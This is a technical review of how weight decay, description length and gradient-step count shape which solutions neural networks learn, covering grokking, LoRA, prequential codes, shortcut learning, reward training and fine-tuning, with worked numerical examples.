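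Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why weight decay so often seems necessary for grokking. Without it, the logits grow until they cause rounding errors in the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, the loss on that example becomes exactly zero and much of the gradient disappears. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay, and their norms rose substantially. They also found that after a network fits the data, most of each update just scales up the logits. Removing that part led to quick generalisation.

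Lyu and Li's theorem predicts that the weight norm will rise under cross-entropy, so a rising norm doesn't contradict a preference for small weights relative to the margin. But this argument doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' networks, because they were trained with squared error, which doesn't fall when outputs go beyond their targets.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent also has an implicit bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay.

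A more direct test is to hold the total norm fixed throughout training, as Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) did in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a preprint on small networks. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but within 15% of the usual value, each 10% increase roughly doubled the delay. The pattern changed with layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that rescales activations and so makes the output less dependent on the size of the weights. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that a penalty on the geometry of a network's internal representations sped up grokking more than the best setting of weight decay, so controlling the norm isn't the only way to speed it up.

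Too much weight decay prevents generalisation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), the share of very small networks that grokked was 20% with no decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to show how this can happen. One feature of size $\varepsilon$ always predicts the label, and many noise features of size 1 are unrelated to it but can fit some of the training labels by chance. If $q$ is the share of the labels' variation that the noise can't fit, then training with decay $\lambda$ gives the predictive feature a final contribution of

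$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

where 1 is a perfect fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a decay of 0.001 leaves the predictive feature with a contribution of about 0.9. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the same decay removes the feature altogether, even though it predicts every label. A faint feature needs large weights, so it is expensive by this measure no matter how reliable it is.

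### A case where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example in which gradient descent does the opposite of minimising a norm. A linear network multiplies two or more trainable matrices together, and training fits the product to three known entries of

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The usual matrix norms are smallest at $x = 0$. But Razin and Cohen prove that, with squared error and no weight decay, at least half of random starts near zero send $x$ towards infinity as the loss approaches zero. Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit, while the matrix gets closer to having rank one, where one row is a multiple of the other. The singular values are both 1 at $x = 0$, but about 10.1 and 0.1 at $x = 10$. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes this implicit bias better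 than small norm does.

Explicit weight decay would favour a different answer. For a product of two matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the product's singular values, and here the singular values sum to $\sqrt{x^2 + 4}$. A very small penalty therefore favours a solution near $x = 0$. So evidence about what weight decay favours may not show what gradient descent favours without it, even with the same data and network.

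### Whether fine-tuning lasts long enough

Most of this evidence comes from long training runs with strong weight decay. Varma and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a decay $\lambda$ of 1. If nothing opposes the decay, a weight shrinks to about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of its original size after $T$ steps. At their settings, it loses 63% of its size in 1,000 steps and 99.8% in 6,000. In a hypothetical fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, it would lose only 0.03% in 3,000 steps.

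A longer run or a larger learning rate would narrow this gap. The decay coefficient is also hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best coefficient for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5,000 times the best one for a simpler network trained with SGD. Still, in a short run, weight decay will often be too weak to replace one solution with another.

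The maximum-margin result is also hard to apply to fine-tuning. Language models usually have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make the network non-homogeneous. Even in the two-feature model, where the theorem holds, larger initial weights made the wait much longer. Weight norm may matter more in pretraining, which lasts long enough to affect which features a network has and how strong they are.

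### Weight decay on an adapter

With LoRA, weight decay penalises something else. The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to each chosen weight matrix is a product of two trainable ones, so the weights become

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

with the pretrained $W_0$ frozen. Weight decay applies only to $A$ and $B$, so it adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(|A|^2 + |B|^2)$. If this penalty drives $A$ and $B$ to zero, $W$ returns to $W_0$. It is a penalty on movement away from the pretrained weights, and the size of $W$ doesn't enter into it.

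If $A$ and $B$ were single numbers, $\frac{1}{2}(A^2 + B^2)$ would be at least $|BA|$, with equality when $|A| = |B|$, so the lowest penalty for a given change would be $\lambda$ times the size of the change. Gning and Dohmatob use the same identity for the predictive feature in their model, whose coefficient is also a product of two trainable numbers. For matrices, the lowest penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values of $BA$. Among changes of the same Euclidean length, the penalty is lower for those concentrated in a few directions. For a change of length 1, it is $\lambda$ if there is one nonzero singular value and $2\lambda$ if there are four equal ones.

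AdamW doesn't minimise exactly this penalty, because it rescales the gradient but not the decay. Its decay still pulls $W$ towards $W_0$, though the pull may again be weak in a short run. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't apply directly, because multiplying $A$ and $B$ by a constant leaves the contribution of $W_0$ unchanged.

The reference point can change which feature the two-feature model follows. With squared error and pretrained weights of (−1, 1), the smallest fit follows $a$ when the features conflict and the nearest fit follows $b$, as the last section showed. If we train the weights themselves for long enough with very small decay, they end near the smallest fit. If we freeze the pretrained weights and train an adapter instead, the fit with the lowest penalty is the nearest one, because the weights form a matrix with one row and the sum of the singular values of the change is therefore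 its Euclidean length.

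## Length of the shortest description

Training an adapter moves the reference point for weight decay from zero to the pretrained weights. Description length involves a similar choice, because a code can describe a solution from scratch or take the pretrained network as given. The prequential code describes the training labels rather than the solution. People call a solution "simple" based on any of these codes, for instance when they predict what goals an AI system will learn. Testing the claim that training favours simple solutions therefore requires specifying which code is meant.

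All of these codes rely on one rule. If a sender and a receiver agree that an outcome has probability $p$, the sender can transmit it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use this rule to define a two-part code. The sender transmits a model $h$, then the labels $Y$ for inputs $X$ that the receiver already has. The total length is

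$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

where $\alpha(h)$ is the probability that both sides gave the model before seeing any labels. A model that memorises makes the second term small and the first term large. But if several solutions fit the labels perfectly, the second term is zero for all of them, and their ranking depends entirely on $\alpha$.

### Describing the function from scratch

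The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every function. This result, called the invariance theorem, holds because each language can run programs written in the other with an interpreter. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so experiments use substitute measures.

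In fine-tuning, the constant may be larger than the differences we care about. Every rule in the film-review experiment needs a program that can write fluent positive and negative reviews, which might take millions of bits. The rules differ only in a short test for a high rating or for the word "review". An interpreter could easily be longer than that test, so we can't use the theorem to decide which rule is simpler.

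In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) give evidence that networks favour simple functions. They studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the counts fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

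The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method shortens their tables of outputs a lot. This matches a general upper bound on the probability that random weights give a function $f$:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}$ is an approximate complexity, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000. The choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference. A larger network showed a similar pattern on 1,000 photographs under a different measure of complexity.

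Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the bound shows what form any bias should take but doesn't prove that a network is biased. To extend the result from random weights to trained ones, they assume that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. This would make simple solutions likely because they occupy more of the weight space.

That assumption is hard to apply to fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from (1, 1) always ends at (0.6, 0.2), however much of the line of solutions lies elsewhere. Fine-tuning also starts from one setting of the weights, produced by pretraining. A complicated function could be much closer to that setting than a simple function that occupies most of the weight space.

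### Describing the change to a pretrained network

A code that takes the pretrained network as given has to describe only the change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made an early attempt to measure how short that description can be. They restricted the weights to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

where $v$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The receiver can regenerate $P$ from a random seed, so the sender needs to transmit only the seed and $v$. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from training all the weights.

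For the larger version of RoBERTa, the intrinsic dimension was about 200 on a task of recognising paraphrases. At 32 bits each, 200 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. The smaller version of BERT needed about 1,600. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. They concluded that pretraining implicitly shortens the description of the average language task. The 90% target is lenient, since guessing earns part of the score. However, $P$ is random, and a better choice might need fewer numbers.

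More recent updates are much smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.6-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to solve school maths problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Their method finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix and recombines them using the trained numbers, each shared across many matrices. With reinforcement learning, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

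The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, while one of its tables gives 88.2%. The table gives a score of 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Averaged over the table's six maths tests, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on written solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83% on GSM8K. They suggest that the model also has to store much of a written solution's incidental wording, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. They also suggest, but didn't test, that 13 numbers can be enough because the model already has the knowledge it needs and has to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. The results cover only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers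 as Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems.

These experiments show that useful changes with short descriptions exist, but not that ordinary fine-tuning finds them, because the method allowed only changes with short descriptions. A change with a short description can still move the weights a long way. For example, "double every weight" takes only a few bits to describe, but it moves the weights a distance equal to their norm. Conversely, a tiny random change to each of a billion weights can move them only a short distance and still take at least a billion bits to describe.

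### The cost of naming a feature

The code for the change seems to give a strong argument for concept reuse. Suppose that a network represents a million features and that both sides have a numbered list of them. Naming one takes

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20 \text{ bits}$$

If a feature is a direction in the space of 4,096 activations, describing a new one at 8 bits per activation would take about 33,000 bits. Reusing an existing feature appears to take less than a thousandth as many.

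The 20 bits cover only an index into a list, and the list may add to the description's length. A list of a million directions at the same precision takes up about 4 gigabytes. If a fixed procedure can extract the list from the pretrained weights, the sender can transmit the program for that procedure instead, but somebody has to specify the procedure. The code also gives every feature a name of the same length. If features that tasks often use had shorter names, a common feature might take 10 bits and a rare one 30.

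The description must also specify how the feature affects behaviour. In the film-review experiment, it has to include how much more likely a high rating makes positive text, and which weights cause this. If the network already has a mechanism for writing in a given mood, a few more bits may be enough to connect the rating to it, but describing a new mechanism could take far more bits than the name.

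The concept may not be a single feature either. If ratings are whole numbers and the network has a separate feature for each one, "above six" means seven, eight, nine or ten. Naming four features out of a million, in any order, takes about 75 bits, while the word "review" might still take 20, so the proxy would have the shorter description. If the network has one feature for high ratings, both rules take 20 bits, and rules that combine the two features take about 40. So even if naming existing features takes few bits, we can't tell which of them a network will use without knowing how it represents them.

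### Coding the labels during training

The prequential code doesn't require anyone to describe the weights. Suppose that the sender and receiver have the same pretrained network, training program and inputs, but only the sender has the labels. They proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first label using the probabilities that the pretrained network gives, at a cost of $-\log_2 p_{\theta_0}(y_1 \mid x_1)$ bits.
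2. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train their copies of the network on that example. The copies stay identical, because both sides run the same program.
3. The sender encodes the second label with the updated network, both sides train on it, and so on.

After $n$ examples, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The description length, in bits, is the sum of the network's cross-entropy losses during the first pass through the data. The lower the probability the network assigns to the correct label, the more bits that label adds.

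The total number of bits depends on how fast the network learns. For example, suppose a model with one weight $w$, starting at zero, gives label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$ and sees four examples in a row with input 1 and label 1. With a learning rate of 1, encoding the labels takes 1, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.39 bits, or about 2.6 in total. With the same data and rule but a learning rate of 4, it takes 1, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.09 bits, or about 1.4 in total.

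The description length also depends on the order of the examples. With a learning rate of 1, if three examples have inputs 1, 1 and 2 and all have label 1, their labels take 1.91 bits to encode in that order and 1.81 if the 2 comes first. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that order doesn't affect the expected total if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. It still affects the total for a single run, and a deliberate curriculum could also change the average.

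The length of a prequential code therefore depends partly on learning speed. The claims that a solution is simple by this measure and that it is quick to learn overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Excess description length

Even a fully trained network may be unable to predict every label, so part of the prequential code length reflects noise in the data. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL) as

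$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta^*$ is the final set of weights and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples. The final weights may come from many further passes through the data, but the sum covers only the first. On a graph of the loss during that pass, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the amount of generalisable information that the weights have absorbed from the data.

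This interpretation works best when the training procedure stays the same. If both runs of the one-weight model continue until the test loss is almost zero, their EDLs are about 2.6 and 1.4 bits, even though they make nearly the same predictions. The slower learner has a higher EDL, but it hasn't learned a more complicated rule. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the algorithm as informative, and advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing tasks or models.

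They prove that EDL is non-negative on average if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the test set is separate, and training is "population-monotonic", meaning that no update raises the expected loss over that distribution. Because each example is a fresh draw, the model's expected loss when it first sees the example equals its loss over the whole distribution at that moment. If this loss never rises, no term in the sum is on average below the final test loss. The condition can fail if the learning rate is too large or if training continues long after the model starts to overfit.

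Random labels show why the condition matters. With $k$ equally likely random labels, a model that keeps its predictions uniform has a loss of $\log_2 k$ bits per example both in the first pass and on the test set, so its EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues conclude that expected EDL is zero for random labels in general, but this holds only if the model doesn't become overconfident. Suppose a model stays near 50% during the first pass through 1,000 random binary labels, then memorises them over many more passes and becomes 99% confident in its guesses on new inputs. Half of those guesses are wrong, so its test loss is about 3.3 bits per example and its EDL is about −2,300 bits.

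In Donoway and colleagues' second toy case, an ideal learner considers $m$ rules equally likely, then sees one example whose label only one of the rules predicts. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by $\log_2 m$ bits. They say the example contributes $\log_2 k$ bits to EDL, where $k$ is the number of possible labels, but they also assume that the rules split evenly among the labels. If only one rule predicts the observed label, an even split requires $k = m$, so the two figures are equal.

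Suppose a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules that predict binary labels. If one rule predicts 1 for an example and the rest predict 0, the learner gives label 1 a probability of 1/1,024. Seeing that label provides 10 bits and identifies the rule. If the remaining rules instead split evenly on each example, each label provides 1 bit and rules out half of them, so the learner needs 10 examples. With a million rules, it would need about 20, one for each bit needed to identify a rule. A single binary label can therefore provide many bits, but only when the learner strongly expected the other one. A network trained by gradient descent may also need several updates to learn what an ideal learner gets from one example.

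Format learning, another of their toy cases, can make EDL misleading. Suppose that each answer initially takes 20 bits to encode because the model doesn't know the required format, and that this number falls steadily to zero over 10 examples. The content of the answer initially takes another 2 bits, falling to zero over 1,000 examples. EDL per example is then about 11 bits after 10 examples, 0.7 after 300 and 1.1 after 1,000.

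Donoway and colleagues want to use EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches a new one. They expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more data in the first case and to rise at first in the second. Someone who stopped at 300 examples would see a fall and might conclude that the model already had the ability, when it had mostly learned the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also report, from a companion study, that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information it needed later by a factor of 10 to 100. This suggests that the prequential code can detect what a model already knows, if the algorithm and format are controlled.

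### Probing by description length

The prequential code also gives a better way to test whether a network represents a feature. A probe with enough capacity can reach high accuracy by memorising, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about what the network represents. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed this with ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They trained one probe to predict the part of speech of each word and another to predict a tag they had assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's first layer, which represents words without their context, the probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%. But the code for the random tags was 302,000 bits long, compared with 173,000 for parts of speech. The probe could learn the random tags only word by word, so words it had not seen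 before kept adding many bits to the code long after the other probe had found a pattern.

Voita and Titov compared this with a two-part code that includes the cost of the probe's own weights. The two-part code gave 267,000 and 163,000 bits, with similar trends in other layers. They concluded that needing few examples and needing only a small probe both reflect a strong regularity in the data. This conclusion is an empirical result about these probes, and they mention earlier work on image networks in which the two kinds of code differed widely.

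Their version of the prequential code depends less on the number of training steps. They trained a probe on 0.1% of the data and used it to encode the next 0.1%, then trained another on the first 0.2%, and so on, roughly doubling the data each time. Because each probe can train until it stops improving, a low learning rate adds less to the code length than it would in a single pass. The code length therefore depends mostly on how many examples the probe needs. Lovering and colleagues use a code length of this kind as their measure of extractability, to predict what a model will learn during fine-tuning.

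### From short descriptions to gradient descent

Even with a fixed code, the shortest solution may not be the one that gradient descent finds. In the earlier example with one strong feature and twenty weak ones, if all 21 belong to a list of a million, naming the strong one takes 20 bits and naming all 21 takes about 350. But gradient descent from zero uses all of them, because each step changes every weight that would reduce the error and there is no penalty for using more features. When the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones, the trained model follows the weak ones, while the shorter solution follows the strong one.

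Shaw and colleagues tested a more favourable case, in which the training objective rewards short descriptions. Their encoding gives a network a short description if its weights cluster around a few values. The task was parity, deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They first built a transformer by hand that solves the task at every length they tested and takes about 870 bits to describe. Then they trained the same kind of network from random weights on the same objective. It classified every training sequence correctly, but its weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe, and it was right on only 60.4% of longer sequences. Ordinary training without the objective reached 56.4% on the longer sequences.

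The short solution scored much better on the objective, but the optimiser didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues saw a possible reason in a smaller network on a simpler task. The values that the weights should cluster around are learned during training, and there they merged into one broad cluster instead of several narrow ones. Better optimisation might avoid this. Starting from a pretrained network might also help, since a network that already computes something close to parity would need to learn less. But that would change where the search starts, not the 870 bits.

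The prequential code has the same problem, even though every solution it describes is one that training has found. After the last label, the receiver has an exact copy of the network and can repeat any further passes without receiving more data. The labels therefore fully describe the fine-tuned weights to anyone who has the pretrained network, the inputs and the training program. The sender can transmit 1,000 binary labels uncompressed in 1,000 bits, even if training changed billions of weights in complicated ways. This upper limit is the same whether the network learned to follow the rating or the word "review", so it can't explain why training produced one rule and not the other.

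## Number of gradient steps

Prequential code length depends partly on learning speed, which step count measures directly. Learning speed here means how quickly a model trains, though people also use "speed" for how quickly a finished model computes an answer.

The argument for using step count is that gradient descent tends to keep the first solution that fits the data. Gradient descent changes the weights only while there is some error to correct. If one solution removes the error quickly, little error remains to drive the learning of slower ones.

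### How an early feature removes the error

The two-weight problem from the first section shows this when the program stores the weights as squares, $u^2$ and $v^2$. The remaining error is then $r = 1 - u^2 - 2v^2$. With half the squared error as the loss and tiny steps, the trainable numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2ru, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 4rv$$

While $r$ is close to 1, both grow exponentially, but $v$ grows at twice the rate. If both start at 0.01, training ends with weights of about 0.007 and 0.496, so the second weight supplies over 99% of the output. Without the second input, the first weight would have grown to 1. When the program stores the weights directly, the second weight supplies only 80% of the output, so an early lead matters more when small weights grow in proportion to their size.

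*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar effect with cross-entropy, where an example's effect on the weight update is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong label. If a quickly learned feature raises the probability of the correct label from 50% to 99%, that example then contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning anything else.

Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Each feature has a strength $s$, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to movement of the weights in one direction, and the trained network has a response $z^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

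$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that making the first feature stronger reduces the final response to the second. They prove that this happens in the kernel regime with two classes and weight decay, when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly across the training examples.

A linear model with cross-entropy and weight decay has a single best solution, which training would reach whatever order it learned the features in, so the theorem doesn't show that feature 1 dominates because it is learned first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear model with squared error that illustrates the same point. Suppose that 95% of the examples form one cluster and 5% form another, with means of length 1 at right angles and a variance of 0.1 within each cluster. The paper's formula gives final weights of about 0.90 and 0.33 for the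 two clusters' features. If the variance is nearly zero, both weights are about 1. The model learns the larger cluster's feature faster in either case, but that feature dominates the final model only when the examples vary enough within each cluster.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate the groups by a narrow margin, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam didn't change this. With a penalty on the size of the outputs, the network learned a curved boundary with a wider margin, because the penalty limited how confident it could become from the horizontal coordinate alone. However, Lim and colleagues show that the feature learned faster can still dominate in a linear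 model under such a penalty.

### What networks learn first

Networks often learn simple functions first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could explain in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They first calculated how much information the network's predictions gave about the correct labels, then how much of that information the simpler classifier's predictions already gave.

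One task was to distinguish the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from the last five. When the network first matched the performance of a linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's success. A random classifier with the same accuracy explained only 31%, so accuracy alone doesn't account for the overlap. In a deeper network, a six-layer classifier explained 72% of the success at a later stage, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

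The network kept what it had learned in the linear phase even when training continued until it fit every example. It also learned more complicated functions later, because no linear classifier did well on this task.

The outcome differs when the simple feature leaves no error. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. Shah and colleagues found that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change the predictions. Larger networks and several methods meant to improve robustness gave the same result.

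Researchers have found a similar order in other kinds of model. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models match overall word frequencies very early in training, and learn early which words tend to follow which. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators learn relations between pairs of inputs before more complicated ones. But *Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in natural data happen to be simple.

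A preference for simple functions doesn't have to come from learning speed, either. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which optimisers that don't use gradients also favoured simple solutions. The explanation offered there is that simple solutions occupy far more of the weight space, as Valle Pérez and colleagues argued.

Most of this evidence comes from networks with random initial weights. After pretraining, a concept that would take a long time to learn from scratch may already be easy to read from the activations. Consistent with this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two image features predicted the labels equally well, models usually favoured the one that was easier to read with a linear probe before training.

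### When availability beats accuracy

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Its experiments used inputs made from two features. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable but had a larger scale in the input. When the difference in scale was large enough, nonlinear networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. The same thing happened in images where the colour of a square was the core feature and the colour of a larger circle was the shortcut.

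The bias increased with depth, and linear networks had little of it. In the two-feature model from the section on distance, a factor of 3 determined which feature dominated, but the features were equal in every training example. In these experiments the features often disagreed, so a linear model could learn from the data how much weight to give each one.

For very wide ReLU networks, the paper derives an approximate rule that the feature with the larger $a\mu$ has more influence, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is the distance of its average value from zero, measured in standard deviations. Under the paper's assumptions, $\mu$ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less accurate feature therefore has more influence if its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

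These results are weaker evidence for step count than they may seem, because a larger scale both makes a feature faster to learn and reduces how far the weights must move to use it. The experiments varied the scale and recorded which feature the trained network used, so they don't show whether the number of steps or the distance mattered.

### Training with a reward

Reward training separates the two costs more clearly. Suppose that a model has one adjustable logit $z$ and shows a behaviour with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reward is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is $p$. Following the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps gives

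$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is small, so is the gradient, because the model rarely produces the output that would earn the reward. To find the time needed to reach a probability of 0.5, where $z = 0$, we integrate $1/(p(1-p)) = e^z + 2 + e^{-z}$ from the starting logit $z_0$:

$$T = e^{-z_0} - e^{z_0} - 2z_0$$

From a starting probability of 0.1, the logit must rise by 2.2, which takes 13.3 units of time. From 0.001, it must rise by 6.9, which takes 1,013 units. The distance is about 3.1 times as large, but the time is about 76 times as long.

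Most of this difference comes from the update rule. With labels and cross-entropy, the model receives the correct answer even if it would have produced a different one, and the logit changes at the rate $1-p$. Some reward methods divide the updates by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Update rule | Rate of change of the logit | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.5 | Ratio |
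|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | $p(1-p)$ | 1,013 | 13.3 | 76 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 63.2 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Labels with cross-entropy | $1-p$ | 7.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Sign of the gradient only | 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Only the last rule makes time proportional to distance. Using labels to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 4.8 units of time. Switching to reward after that saves about 1,000 units compared with using reward throughout, although the logit ends in the same place. A behaviour can therefore take many steps to learn from reward even if the network represents the relevant concept well, because the network seldom acts on it.

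In practice, the program has to estimate the gradient from sampled outputs. If each output has a 0.001 probability of showing the behaviour, only about 10% of batches of 100 outputs contain it. The other 90% earn no reward, so this simple method leaves the weights unchanged. With batches of 1,000, about 63% contain the behaviour. Larger batches can therefore reduce the number of updates without reducing the number of outputs the model has to generate.

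Reward training can also keep a slower solution rare. Suppose two behaviours earn the same reward and start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. If each has its own logit, that logit rises at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times the probability that an output earns no reward. The first logit initially rises 100 times as fast as the second, and the ratio then grows. By the end of training, the second behaviour accounts for less than 1% of the rewarded outputs. In a real network, behaviours share weights, so rewarding one can also make another more likely.

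### How quickly an old ability returns

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) gives more direct evidence about what fine-tuning changes. Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on artificial tasks, including counting the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one.

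If only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting *b*, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that followed this pattern. If *b* was more common in pretraining and some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, the model learned to count *b* on other strings too. The model reused an ability from pretraining in both cases, but which one depended on the pretraining data and on whether the fine-tuning data included exceptions.

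Jain and colleagues use "wrapper" to mean a small change that redirects an existing ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5–15 neurons made the model count *a* again and lowered its performance on the new task. A linear probe could still recover the count of *a* from the activations.

They then trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. Models with enough practice at counting *b* in pretraining recovered within 100–1,000 updates, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A model pretrained to count *b* took about 4,500 updates to learn to count *a*, and needed the higher of the two learning rates. Compared with that model, the models with enough practice needed far fewer updates, but those with little practice needed only about a third fewer.

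A test with small language models that write children's stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Some versions still wrote many twists after the first stage, which gave them a head start in the second. The fairest comparison is between a version that still wrote twists in 12% of its stories and a control model with the same rate that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of retraining, the first model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300, the rates were 69% and 44%, but by 3,000 the control had caught up.

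This is good evidence that fine-tuning can leave an old ability largely intact. It is weaker evidence that the network reused the ability because doing so took the fewest steps. The recovery starts from different weights and uses different data, so we can't infer from its length how long each possible solution would have taken to learn during the original fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also call the recovery "sample-efficient", although their figures are in updates.

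At a higher learning rate, the probe became less accurate in models that had little practice counting *b*, so some of the apparent preservation may come from the low learning rate. Anguita and colleagues show that reuse doesn't require stopping training early. Their simplified networks train until no error remains, and the solution still depends on pretraining at some initial weight scales, though not at others.

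### Changing the optimiser changes the order

If we measure by fewest steps, we need to specify which optimiser's steps to count. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for language models. Muon makes the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix update about equal, so weak features get updates about as large as strong ones.

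In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns features one at a time, and a feature of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all the features simultaneously, each in a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two features have strengths of 4 and 1, the weaker one takes four times as long as the stronger one under gradient descent, but half as long under simplified Muon.

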